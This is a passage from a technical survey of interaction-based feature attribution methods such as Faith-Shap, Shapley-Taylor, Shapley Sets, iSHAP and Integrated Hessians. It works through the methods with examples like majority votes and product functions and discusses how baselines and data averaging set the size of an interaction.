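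Without the factor $4 - 6p$, the integral is the Shapley value. The factor falls from 4 at $p = 0$ to zero at $p = \tfrac23$ and −2 at $p = 1$. The main effect therefore gives a large positive weight to what an input adds when few others are present, and a negative weight to what it adds when more than two thirds of the inputs are present. In the three-way product, an input adds something only when both others are present, so its main effect is negative. An input that never raises the output can have a positive main effect if it lowers the output only when many others are present.

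### Faith-Banzhaf

The constraints at the empty and full sets make the total exact but the other predictions somewhat less accurate. Tsai and colleagues also describe an index without these constraints, Faith-Banzhaf, which gives all $2^n$ subsets the same weight. It replaces efficiency with a merging rule, under which the top-order score of two inputs fused into one equals the sum of their separate scores. Tsai and colleagues prove that, for three or more inputs, Faith-Banzhaf is the only faithful index that satisfies this rule and linearity, symmetry and dummy.

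The unweighted fit is older than the name. Marichal and Mathonet's *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) credits Hammer and Holzman with showing that the fit's top-order coefficients are the Banzhaf interaction scores. Marichal and Mathonet generalized the fit by weighting the subsets unequally.

For the three-way product at order 2, Faith-Banzhaf gives each pair ½ and each single input −¼, and it predicts ⅛ for the empty set. Its predictions are off by ⅛ on each of the eight subsets, so its mean squared error is 1/64, compared with 1/48 for Faith-Shap. This makes Faith-Banzhaf the better choice for predicting the output on a random subset. But its main effects and pairs sum to ¾, while the output changes by 1. In a model like this one, an analyst who needs to explain all of an applicant's 40 points would find a quarter of the change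 missing.

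## Leaving interactions undivided: grouped inputs and full lists of terms

When an interaction involves too many inputs to have its own entry, Faith-Shap and the other indices have to reassign it to smaller sets of inputs. An analyst can avoid this by attributing each joint effect as a whole to the full set of inputs that produce it.

The case for leaving interactions undivided is that a model's outputs determine the size of a joint effect but not how to divide it among the inputs, as in the two-input example. Unlike people sharing a payout, inputs don't need individual shares, so an analyst can report the joint effect as a whole.

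Dividing an interaction among inputs also hides information. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) explains how a language model scores the review "Her acting never fails to impress". The review scores +0.98, and masking "never" lowers the score to −0.96. The words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative term, and the pair has a strongly positive one. A single share per word would combine the negative terms with the positive one.

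### Giving a group one number

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) leaves interactions undivided by giving one number to each group of interacting inputs. Its example is $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, with a reference value of 0 for each input. The Möbius terms are 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$. Dividing the pair's term equally gives every input a share of 1, the same as for $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. But in the example, setting either $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, while setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers it by 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to the pair.

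In general, the method looks for groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$ such that no interaction involves inputs from two different groups. The groups' outputs then add up exactly:

$$v(N) - v(\emptyset) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[v(G_j) - v(\emptyset)\big].$$

Sivill and Flach prove that each bracket is the group's Shapley value when the group counts as a single input. Since no joint terms remain between groups, every rule for dividing such terms gives the same result.

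A group's attribution includes the effects its members have alone, so it doesn't measure the size of their interaction. The model $x_1 + 2(x_2 + x_3 - x_2x_3)$ gets the same attributions as before, 1 for the first input and 2 for the pair. Here either member of the pair produces the full 2 alone, and the interaction term is −2.

To find the groups, Sivill and Flach adapt an algorithm from numerical optimization called Recursive Decomposition Grouping. Its basic step tests whether two sets of inputs $A$ and $B$ interact. With $v(\emptyset)$ set to zero, they count as interacting if

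$$\big|v(A \cup B) - v(A) - v(B)\big| > \varepsilon.$$

The algorithm first tests one input against all the others together. If it finds no interaction, that input forms its own group, and one test has replaced $n-1$ pairwise tests. Otherwise, it splits the others in half and tests each half, continuing until it finds the individual inputs that interact with the first. It adds these to the first input's group and tests the larger group against the remaining inputs. When the group stops growing, the algorithm moves on to the next unassigned input. In the example, testing input 1 against the other two gives $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$, so input 1 forms its own group. Testing input 2 against input 3 gives $2 - 0 - 0 = 2$, so they form a group together. Sivill and Flach give a running time of order $n \log n$.

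The shortcut can miss interactions that cancel each other. For $x_1(x_2 - x_3)$ at $(1,1,1)$, the test of input 1 against the other two gives zero, although input 1 interacts with both. The algorithm draws its test cases at random from the data, so exact cancellation is unlikely for continuous inputs, but partial cancellation can still bring the result below $\varepsilon$. Sivill and Flach also found that the groups varied a lot with $\varepsilon$ under the conditional value function, which treats correlated inputs as interacting.

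The first experiment in the Shapley Sets paper used three formulas with seven inputs each. Shapley Sets had an average error of zero on all three, while the Shapley value had average errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540. However, the paper defined the correct answer for an input as the value of its whole group. For $2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the correct answer is then 2 for each input, so any division of the 2 between them counts as an error. The zero errors show that the algorithm found the right groups, but they are not evidence that grouping inputs is better than dividing interaction effects among them.

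In a second, more informative experiment, Sivill and Flach trained a model on data in which two of the five inputs were correlated, then added a copy of one input that had no effect on the true outcome. With the conditional value function, the error of the Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150. The error of Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074, because the copy joined the group of the input it duplicated.

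On three benchmark datasets, Sivill and Flach removed the top-ranked input or group and measured how close the prediction came to the reference. They claim that Shapley Sets scores best on all three, but in their results for the Diabetes data, Tree SHAP scores better (0.010) than the two versions of Shapley Sets (0.081 and 0.050). The 0.010 may be a misprint, since Kernel SHAP scores 0.103 on the same data. Sivill and Flach concede that the comparison may be less reliable because removing a group can take away several inputs at once.

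### Limiting the size of groups

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, also divide the inputs into groups, but they allow some error in exchange for smaller groups. With $v(\emptyset)$ again set to zero, their method, iSHAP, looks for the partition $\Pi$ that minimizes

$$\Big(f(x) - \sum_{S \in \Pi} v(S)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{S \in \Pi} \frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}.$$

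The first part measures how far the groups' separate outputs are from the prediction. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each pair of inputs that share a group. Without this penalty, a single group containing every input would always be optimal. For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, three of the five partitions show the trade-off.

| Groups | Sum of group outputs | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
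| 1, 2 and 3 separate | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 separate, 2 and 3 together | 3 | 0 | $\lambda$ |
| all together | 3 | 0 | $3\lambda$ |

The middle partition is best for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 4. Xu and colleagues used 0.005 in their synthetic tests.

Once it has the partition, iSHAP computes the Shapley values of the groups. It therefore divides any remaining interactions between groups equally among the groups involved, and these values add up exactly to the prediction.

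Ten inputs have 115,975 possible partitions, so Xu and colleagues first rule out most of them with a statistical test. They run the model many times, including each input with probability one half, and use the same runs to test every pair of inputs. For each pair, they sort the runs by whether both, one or neither is present. They then use Welch's t-test, which compares averages without assuming equal variances, to check whether the two inputs' effects are additive on average. If the effects depart significantly from additivity, they link the pair. Inputs may share a group only if a path of links connects them.

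The test measures an average over contexts, so it can miss the same interactions as the Shapley interaction index. It finds no links in a majority vote of three, although that model consists entirely of interactions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can wrongly exclude a pair. The partition criterion has a similar weakness because it checks only the total. For $x_1x_2 - x_3x_4$ at $(1,1,1,1)$, the prediction and the sum of the four separate outputs are both 0, so the criterion ranks four single inputs above the two interacting pairs.

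In tests on random sums of products and sine functions with known groups, iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than n-Shapley values for up to 10 inputs, the most that the n-Shapley software could handle in ten minutes per explanation. The statistical test raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false groups, by 47% for a greedy search that merges groups step by step and by 20% for an exhaustive search. It also cut running time by 53% for the greedy search and by 95% for the exhaustive search.

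Xu and colleagues then checked how well the explanations predict new outputs. They mixed the values of two real cases, added up the contributions of the values they kept, and compared the sum with the model's output. On a credit dataset, iSHAP reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9, while SHAP, n-Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around the case, reached 0.6 to 0.7. But iSHAP can't make a prediction when a mixed case keeps only part of a group, so Xu and colleagues redrew such cases until they got one it could predict. The comparison therefore leaves out the cases that break up an interaction, where a single number per group is least useful.

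In one example from Xu and colleagues, a model correctly predicted that a 55-year-old Covid patient with diabetes and hypertension would survive. SHAP gave hypertension +7.1 percentage points toward survival, which is odd for a known risk factor. iSHAP put age, diabetes and hypertension in one group with a total of 28.8 points, of which 18.6 came from their interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that both conditions reduce survival less at 55 than among the mostly older patients in the data. A full list of terms can be much longer. For a bike-rental prediction with ten inputs, the n-Shapley list had 751 non-zero numbers.

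### Reporting every Möbius term

A full list of Möbius terms leaves interactions undivided without putting inputs into exclusive groups. It reproduces the output for every subset, but $n$ inputs have $2^n$ terms, which is more than a million for twenty inputs. The list is practical only if most of the terms are negligible.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued for several years that a small number of terms is enough to approximate a network's outputs. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that 10 to 100 terms were enough for most of the networks tested. The group's most recent study, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026), covers image classifiers, language models and a classifier of 3D shapes. The average number of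 large terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, and the 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs for all subsets with an $R^2$ of 0.997.

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) partly explain why few interaction terms are large. They assume that no interaction involves more than a certain number of inputs, that the average output rises as more inputs are present, and that it does not fall too sharply when some are masked. From these assumptions they derive an upper limit on the number of large terms, which holds provided positive and negative terms do not nearly cancel. In three language models with ten input words, the limit averaged 184 to 293, and the actual number averaged 29 to 51 out of 1,024. The assumption that average output rises failed for 10% to 15% of the sentences, and these had more large terms,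 43 to 80 on average.

These counts depend on several choices. Zhang and colleagues study only nine or ten inputs at a time. They selected the phrases for language models by hand, and for each image they used the ten most active regions and left the rest unmasked. The counts also depend on the baseline, as Ren, Li and colleagues concede, and they adjust it to shorten the list.

The kinds of terms allowed also affect the length of the list. If any one of ten inputs is enough to produce an output of 1, all 1,023 non-empty sets have a Möbius term of +1 or −1, although the model can be described in one sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore add "OR" terms, which count when at least one member of a set is present. This doubles the number of terms without adding any outputs to determine them, so many lists fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues choose the list with the smallest total of absolute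 values, allowing a small error. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) confirms that optimizing the extraction in this way gives a sparser list than the original Möbius terms, so part of the measured sparsity comes from the search for a sparse list.

Noise is another obstacle, because a term for $s$ inputs adds and subtracts $2^s$ outputs. If the noise in each output is independent and has equal variance, the noise in the term has $2^s$ times that variance. Ren, Gao and colleagues list noise as one case in which sparsity fails, along with outputs that depend on whether the number of inputs present is odd or even.

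In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) asked whether the large terms describe how a network works or are only a convenient way to rewrite its outputs. They looked for the same terms in other cases and other networks. Lists of 30 to 100 common terms covered more than 60% to 80% of the large terms in individual cases from the same category. Between networks trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of the large terms matched, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen sets. Terms carried over less well between cases when the training labels or inputs were noisy.

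Because the large terms recur, they are unlikely to be accidents of a single case. The recurrence is weaker evidence of how the networks work internally, because the Möbius terms depend only on the outputs. Two networks with the same outputs for every subset have the same terms, even if they compute those outputs differently. Li and Zhang hesitate to call these interactions an essential explanation of a network.

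Kang and colleagues, a separate group, also found sparse terms in models for cancer diagnosis, sentiment and question answering. With about 20 inputs, a few thousand of the roughly one million possible terms gave a near-perfect fit. Such sparsity makes estimation feasible for larger models, but few people would read a list that long. An analyst can show only the largest terms, though these won't add up exactly to the total. Zhang and colleagues add a constant to their 100 terms to offset the ones they leave out.

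### Overlapping interactions and decisions about one input

When interactions overlap, grouping can put inputs with no joint term in the same group. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, inputs 1 and 3 have no joint term, but both interact with input 2. At $(1,1,1)$, the full list has two non-zero terms, each equal to 1, while Shapley Sets puts all three inputs in one group with a value of 2. A longer chain of this kind would also form a single group. The function $x_1x_2x_3$ also gets one number for all its inputs. Sivill and Flach concede that a single number for all the inputs is not useful as an explanation.

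A penalty on group size can split the chain, but it brings back an arbitrary choice. With $\lambda$ between ½ and 3, two partitions tie for the best score under iSHAP's criterion. One groups inputs 1 and 2 and leaves 3 alone, giving 1.5 to the pair and 0.5 to input 3. The other groups inputs 2 and 3 and leaves 1 alone, giving 1.5 to the pair and 0.5 to input 1. Xu and colleagues plan to allow an input to belong to several interactions, which would solve this case but make the result closer to a list of terms.

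A more practical objection is that people often have to act on one input. A loan applicant who can pay off a debt but cannot raise her income wants to know what paying off the debt would do, and she cannot learn this from one number for debt and income together. Sivill and Flach reply that an individual share can also mislead her, because the effect of changing one input depends on the others. Xu and colleagues refer users who want to reverse a decision to methods that search for the best set of changes.

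The full list can answer a simpler version of her question. The removal effect of an input, the drop in output when it alone goes back to its reference value, is the sum of all the Möbius terms that contain it:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus i) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T).$$

For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the removal effects of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1, 2 and 2. They cannot be worked out from group totals, because removing one member of a pair whose total is 2 may remove all of that total or none of it. The removal effects add up to 5, although the output changes by 3, because the term $2x_2x_3$ is counted once for each of its two inputs. A user who also needs the individual numbers to add up to 3 has to choose a rule for dividing the 2 between $x_2$ and $x_3$.

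## Is a main effect what an input does alone or on average?

For $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, an order-2 report does not have to divide the $2x_2x_3$ between $x_2$ and $x_3$, because it gives the pair its own number. It also gives each input a number, called its main effect. The Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values all give a main effect of 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to the other two inputs, which is what each input does alone. The methods can disagree when a model contains an interaction among three or more inputs. The Shapley-Taylor index still gives the effect of each input alone, while under the other two methods the main effect also depends on what the input does in combination with others.

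### A vote among three inputs

In the majority vote of three inputs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to each input and ⅓ to each pair at order 2. For Faith-Shap, let $a$ be each main effect. Efficiency makes the prediction $a$ for one input and $a + \tfrac13$ for two, as in the three-way product, but the model now outputs 1 for two inputs. The quantity to minimize is

$$3a^2 + 3\big(a - \tfrac23\big)^2.$$

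The minimum is at $a = \tfrac13$, which leaves 0 for each pair.

| Inputs present | Model output | Shapley-Taylor prediction | Faith-Shap prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |
| two | 1 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared errors, one or two inputs | | 4/3 | 2/3 |

For a majority function, the interaction terms sum to the whole output under the Shapley-Taylor index and to zero under Faith-Shap. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that majority functions are "all about interaction" and find this intuitively reasonable. An analyst who saw only the Faith-Shap report would describe the same function as additive.

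Faith-Shap's squared error is half that of the Shapley-Taylor index. Its pair terms are all zero, so it makes the same predictions as the plain Shapley shares and has the same error. The Shapley-Taylor index has twice the squared error of the shares, even though it reports three more numbers. As with the product, Faith-Shap's advantage depends on squaring the errors, since the absolute errors sum to 2 under both indices.

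The vote is not additive in any ordinary sense, because the second input to arrive adds 1 and the other two add nothing. Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index both give each pair zero, because they weight the joint effects of +1 and −1 equally and the two cancel. The Shapley interaction index also gives the trio −2. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this value "non-intuitive", but their own index also gives −2 at order 3.

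With more voters, one can also vary the number of votes needed. The next table does this for five.

| Votes needed out of five | Shapley-Taylor: each input, each pair | Faith-Shap: each input, each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0.1 | 0.4, −0.1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.1 | 0.2, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 |
| 5 | 0, 0.1 | −0.2, 0.2 |

The Shapley-Taylor values are the same in every row, because one vote is never enough and the total is always 1. The Faith-Shap values differ across the four rules. The pair value is negative when the output rises early and then levels off, and positive when the output rises late. In the last row, the main effects are negative even though no vote ever lowers the model's output.

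### Why the four axioms do not decide

Both indices satisfy linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency, and so does any weighted average of them. For the three-input vote, weighting the two indices equally gives ⅙ to each input and ⅙ to each pair. These six numbers sum to 1, as efficiency requires, because the numbers in both original reports do. Averaging preserves the other three axioms too. The axioms therefore allow a continuous range of reports between "all interaction" and "additive".

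An extra requirement determines each index's point in this range. The Shapley-Taylor index must satisfy the interaction distribution axiom, and Faith-Shap must give the best fit to all subsets. Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom "impoverishes lower-order interactions", since a main effect then depends only on the empty context. They support the objection with two examples in which the empty context is unusual.

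### Eleven people and a task for at least two

In the first example, eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair costs the group $p$ units on average because its members may not cooperate. A group of $s$ people produces

$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le 1, \\[4pt] s - p\,\dfrac{s(s-1)}{2} & \text{if } s \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

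Tsai and colleagues argue that a person's main effect should reflect larger groups as well as what the person produces alone. They therefore consider 1 for each person and about $-p$ for each pair more reasonable than a main effect of 0, though they admit that 0 might seem good because a lone person produces nothing. Their order 2 results are as follows.

| Index | $p = 0.1$: each person, each pair | $p = 0.2$: each person, each pair |
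|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95, −0.091 | 0.95, −0.191 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5, 0 | 0, −0.1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08, −0.113 | 1.08, −0.213 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51, −0.113 | 0.009, −0.213 |

When $p = 0.2$, all eleven people together produce $11 - 0.2 \cdot 55 = 0$, and a lone person also produces 0. The Shapley-Taylor index depends only on these two values here, so it is zero for every person and pair, even though a group of five or six produces 3. When $p = 0.1$, the index is positive for every pair, although each new person adds less than the one before as a group grows beyond two.

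These differences all come from the rule for lone people. Without it, one person would produce 1, the payoff would have no interaction larger than a pair, and Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap would both report main effects of exactly 1 and pair effects of exactly $-p$. The rule changes the output for only 11 of the 2,048 possible groups, but it lowers every Shapley-Taylor main effect from 1 to 0. Since the total stays the same, each of the 55 pair effects rises by 0.2 to make up the missing 11 units. In Faith-Shap, the rule lowers each main effect by only 0.045 and raises each pair effect by 0.009.

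With the rule in place, the example payoffs contain interactions larger than pairs, although Tsai and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that they don't. The rule adds 2 to the Möbius term of every pair, −3 to that of every trio, 4 to that of every group of four, and so on up to −11 for the full group. Without these larger interactions, the two efficient indices would agree in this example.

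Faith-Shap predicts the output of every group of two or more to within 0.14, while the Shapley-Taylor predictions are too low by as much as 3. For one person alone, the output is 0. The Shapley-Taylor index predicts this exactly, but Faith-Shap predicts 0.95 because a formula with one number per person and one per pair cannot give 0 for a group of one and also fit the larger groups. A small weight does not explain the error, since one-person groups carry about 19% of the total weight in Faith-Shap's regression.

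The example therefore supports Faith-Shap if the question is how people contribute across groups of different sizes. But if someone is deciding whether to send one person to do the task, the right answer is 0, and 0.95 would be badly misleading.

### Wind turbines and a misprinted payoff

In the second example, a family of eleven owns one wind turbine, and each member can choose to manage one. Each turbine brings in 3 units of revenue, and building $x$ of them costs $x + 2\log(x+1)$, so the cost per turbine falls as the number rises. If only one member takes part, there is no building cost, because the family already has a turbine.

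The payoff that Tsai and colleagues print for two or more members subtracts $s - 2\log(s+1)$ from the revenue instead of the stated cost. It does not reproduce their results. It gives each member a Shapley share of 2.45, whereas they report 1.55. Subtracting the stated cost, with a natural logarithm, gives

$$v(s) = 2s - 2\log(s+1) \quad \text{for } s \ge 2, \qquad v(1) = 3, \quad v(0) = 0,$$

which does reproduce them. The misprint also undermines the point of the example, because with the printed sign each member from the third onwards would add less than the one before.

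With the correct payoff, Faith-Shap of order 2 gives each member 1.20 and each pair +0.07, while the Shapley-Taylor index of the same order gives each member 3 and each pair −0.29. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair −0.12. Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction because building costs rise more slowly as the family builds more. They say that only the two Banzhaf indices, both at +0.09, capture it, although the +0.07 they report for Faith-Shap is also positive.

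As before, the disagreement in sign comes from the special case for one member. Solo gains of 3 each would add up to 33, but the whole family earns 17.03, so the Shapley-Taylor values for the 55 pairs must sum to −15.97. If a lone member also had to pay the building cost, the solo gain would be 0.61 and each pair would get +0.19.

The negative sign reflects a real effect, since one member earns 3 but two together earn only 1.80, because they give up the free turbine when the second member joins. Members hinder each other at the first step but help each other at every later one. A single number per pair cannot represent both effects, so its sign depends on how much weight the index gives to the first step.

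When all the inputs are interchangeable, as they are in this model, the Shapley interaction index for a pair is the last input's contribution minus the first input's, divided by $n-1$. The last family member adds 1.83 and the first adds 3, so the index is $(1.83 - 3)/10 = -0.12$. Although the index averages over all contexts, the contributions in between cancel out, so it too depends heavily on the exception.

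### Integrated Hessians and the baseline test

A method based on gradients gives main effects another meaning. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, observe that an input's Integrated Gradients share is itself a function of all the inputs. They apply Integrated Gradients to that function a second time and call the method Integrated Hessians. If $\phi_i$ is the share of input $i$, then

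$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j\big(\phi_i(x)\big)$$

measures how much input $j$ contributes to the share of input $i$. They call the diagonal number $\Gamma_{ii}$ the main effect. It equals the input's share minus all its interactions, and the whole matrix adds up to the change in output.

For the product $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the first input a share of $\tfrac12 x_1x_2$. Applying the method again divides this share equally between the two inputs. At $(1,1)$, each main effect is ¼, and the two cells for the pair sum to ½. Half of the interaction is therefore reported as main effects, even though neither input has any effect alone.

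Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, for any monomial with exponents $m_i$ that sum to $M$, input $i$ gets a fraction $m_i^2/M^2$ of the output as its main effect, and the pair $ij$ gets $2m_im_j/M^2$. For $x_1^{100}x_2$, the main effect of the first input is 98% of the output, even though changing this input has no effect while the second is at its baseline.

Janizek and colleagues require a main effect to equal the input's full share if the input has no interactions, and their method, Integrated Hessians, meets this condition. The condition does not cover inputs that do interact. Their example is a network that computes "exclusive or", with a high output when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are on, Integrated Gradients gives the same shares as when both are off, while Integrated Hessians correctly detects a negative interaction between them. For the polynomial version, $x_1 +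 x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, Integrated Hessians gives the pair −1, half of the joint term of −2. It gives each input a main effect of ½, although each input alone raises the output by 1.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a baseline test for interactions to rule out such results. If a pure interaction involves no more inputs than the order of explanation, a method must not assign any part of it to a smaller set. (Their printed formula also covers the set itself, which would leave the interaction unassigned, so it must mean proper subsets.) The Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values pass this test, but Integrated Hessians fails it on $x_1x_2$. They repair Integrated Hessians by first giving single inputs and pairs their own Möbius terms, then applying the method only to what is left.

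The table compares the methods at order 2, with all inputs moving from 0 to 1. The polynomial $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$ replaces the vote because it is differentiable and has the same output for every subset of inputs.

| Method | Two-way product: each input, pair | Majority vote of three: each input, each pair | Four-way product: each input, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 1 | 0, ⅓ | 0, ⅙ |
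| Faith-Shap | 0, 1 | ⅓, 0 | −0.2, 0.3 |
| n-Shapley | 0, 1 | ⅓, 0 | −¼, ⅓ |
| Integrated Hessians | ¼, ½ | 5/18, 1/18 | 1/16, ⅛ |
| Repaired Integrated Hessians | 0, 1 | −2/9, 5/9 | 1/16, ⅛ |

Every report sums to 1. The baseline test determines the first column but not the other two, because the trio and the group of four are too large for an order-2 report. The four methods that pass the baseline test still assign the main effects in the vote three different values (negative, zero and positive). *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) likewise traces the differences between the Shapley-based indices to how they distribute Möbius terms among smaller sets.

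### What each main effect measures

The Shapley-Taylor index reports the solo effect as the main effect. Enouen and Liu call the solo effect the "leave-one-in" value and the removal effect the "leave-one-out" value. The solo effect is easy to check because it takes two runs of the model. But an applicant can't use it to predict what will happen if she changes one thing about her actual application. In the four-way product, an input's main effect is 0 even though taking that input away from the full set removes the whole output.

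Faith-Shap's main effect is also what an input does alone, but in the fitted polynomial instead of the model. It equals the polynomial's prediction for that input alone minus its prediction for no inputs. In the eleven-person example, 0.95 is what a lone person would produce if one-person groups followed the same pattern as larger ones. In the four-way product, −0.2 is the fitted curve's value when one input is present.

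So Faith-Shap only loosely reports what an input does on average. The average over contexts is the Shapley share, which is 0.5 for each of the eleven people when $p = 0.1$. Each person's ten pair numbers sum to −0.91, and Faith-Shap divides the 0.5 into a main effect of 0.95 and half that sum. The order-1 report gives the average without any fitted interactions.

The n-Shapley main effect is an input's share minus half of its pair scores, and it need not match any output of the model or a fitted curve. The main effect in Integrated Hessians measures how far an input's own value accounts for its share. This quantity makes sense, but "main effect" is a poor name for it, because an input can have a large one even if it has no effect by itself.

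Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best and recommend choosing one by its purpose. The solo effect is safer for a reader who will look at the main effects one at a time, since it is at least a fact about the model. Faith-Shap is better for predicting outputs across many subsets, provided the reader uses the main effects and pairwise interactions together and checks how well they fit.

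### Raising the order

The disagreement disappears once the order of explanation reaches the size of the largest interaction, because the Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values then all equal the Möbius terms. Faith-Shap gave a main effect of ⅓ in the three-input vote because it had no term for the three-way interaction. At order 3, which includes that term, the main effect equals the input's solo effect, 0.

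Before that point, raising the order can bring some of the two indices' numbers closer together and move others further apart. In the four-way product at order 3, Faith-Shap gives 0.05 to each input, −0.2 to each pair and 0.5 to each trio, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0, 0 and 0.25. The gap between the main effects shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, but the gap between the pair numbers grows from 0.13 to 0.2. At order 4, both gaps are zero.

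For larger interactions, Faith-Shap's main effect approaches 0 slowly as the order increases. In a ten-way product, it is −0.145 at order 2, then alternates in sign through +0.127, −0.078, +0.035 and −0.011 at orders 3 to 6. The Shapley-Taylor main effect is 0 from order 2 upwards. At order 6, the report contains 847 numbers.

The eleven people are a harder case because the rule for lone people creates interactions of every size. With $p = 0.1$, raising the order from 2 to 3 lowers Faith-Shap's main effect from 0.95 to 0.80 and moves its pair number from −0.091 to almost zero. The Shapley-Taylor main effect stays at 0, but its pair number rises from 0.1 to 1.9, the amount that two people produce together, and each trio gets −0.6 to compensate. The two reports have to match only at order 11.

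Bordt and von Luxburg show this change in meaning in a trained model by plotting the main effect of age in a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income. At order 1, two people of the same age can get different main effects, because these include interactions with each person's other characteristics. These differences shrink as the order rises, and at order 10, which equals the number of inputs, the main effect depends on age alone. The Shapley-Taylor main effect depends on age alone from order 2 onward, because it compares two outputs that are both computed with all the other inputs absent.

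## How the baseline, the data and the output scale set the size of an interaction

With only two inputs, the three Shapley-based indices agree at order 2, and the interaction budget is the pair's Möbius term. That term depends on the four outputs in the value function. An analyst can change these outputs for the same model by using another baseline, averaging over data or measuring the output on another scale.

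### A unique list for each baseline

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that once the baseline is fixed, the Möbius terms are the only full list of interactions that meets their four conditions. For a set $S$ of inputs, let $F_S$ be the model with every input outside $S$ held at its baseline. The difference $F - F_S$ is zero whenever the inputs outside $S$ are at baseline, so $S$ has no interaction in it. Adding a model in which $S$ has no interaction doesn't change the interaction value of $S$, so $S$ has the same value in $F$ and $F_S$. The same holds for every smaller set inside $S$.

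Inputs outside $S$ have no effect on $F_S$, so only $S$ and its subsets can have non-zero numbers for $F_S$. These numbers must add up to $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$, the total change in $F_S$. This gives one equation for every set, and the Möbius terms are the only solution.

The theorem does not determine how lower-order reports divide larger interactions. It also does not determine the baseline, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let the analyst choose separately from the model, or the output scale, since it applies to $f$ and to $\log f$ separately and gives each its own unique list.

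### One product, several baselines

Take $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ and let the baseline be $(b_1, b_2)$. The subtraction gives main effects of $b_2(1-b_1)$ and $b_1(1-b_2)$ and an interaction of

$$m(12) = (1-b_1)(1-b_2).$$

| Baseline | Change to explain | Main effect of input 1 | Main effect of input 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
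| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The change to explain is 1 in three of the four rows, but the interaction in those rows is 1, 0 or −1. Sarpong and Commey use the first and third baselines to show how Integrated Gradients shares can differ without either set being wrong. The shares are ½ and ½ from $(0,0)$, and 0 and 1 from $(1,0)$ because only the second input changes.

For a smooth model of two inputs, calculus separates what belongs to the model from what belongs to the comparison:

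$$m(12) = \int_{b_1}^{x_1}\!\int_{b_2}^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2}(s, t)\; dt\, ds.$$

The mixed derivative inside the integral measures how the slope in one input changes with the other, and it depends only on the model. The baseline sets the region over which it is integrated. For the product, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the interaction is the signed area of the rectangle between the baseline and the case. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the interaction is zero for every baseline.

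### Averaging over the data

An analyst who has no natural baseline can average over the data instead. Suppose the two inputs are independent, each with a mean of ½. Then $v(\emptyset) = \tfrac14$, $v(1) = v(2) = \tfrac12$ and $v(12) = 1$, which gives main effects of ¼ each and an interaction of ¼. The interaction is now a third of the total change, rather than all of it as with a baseline of zero.

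Statisticians know this calculation as functional ANOVA. It writes a whole function as a constant plus a curve for each input, a surface for each pair and so on. The component for a set $S$ is the average output with the inputs in $S$ fixed, minus the components for all smaller subsets:

$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{N \setminus S})\big] - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x).$$

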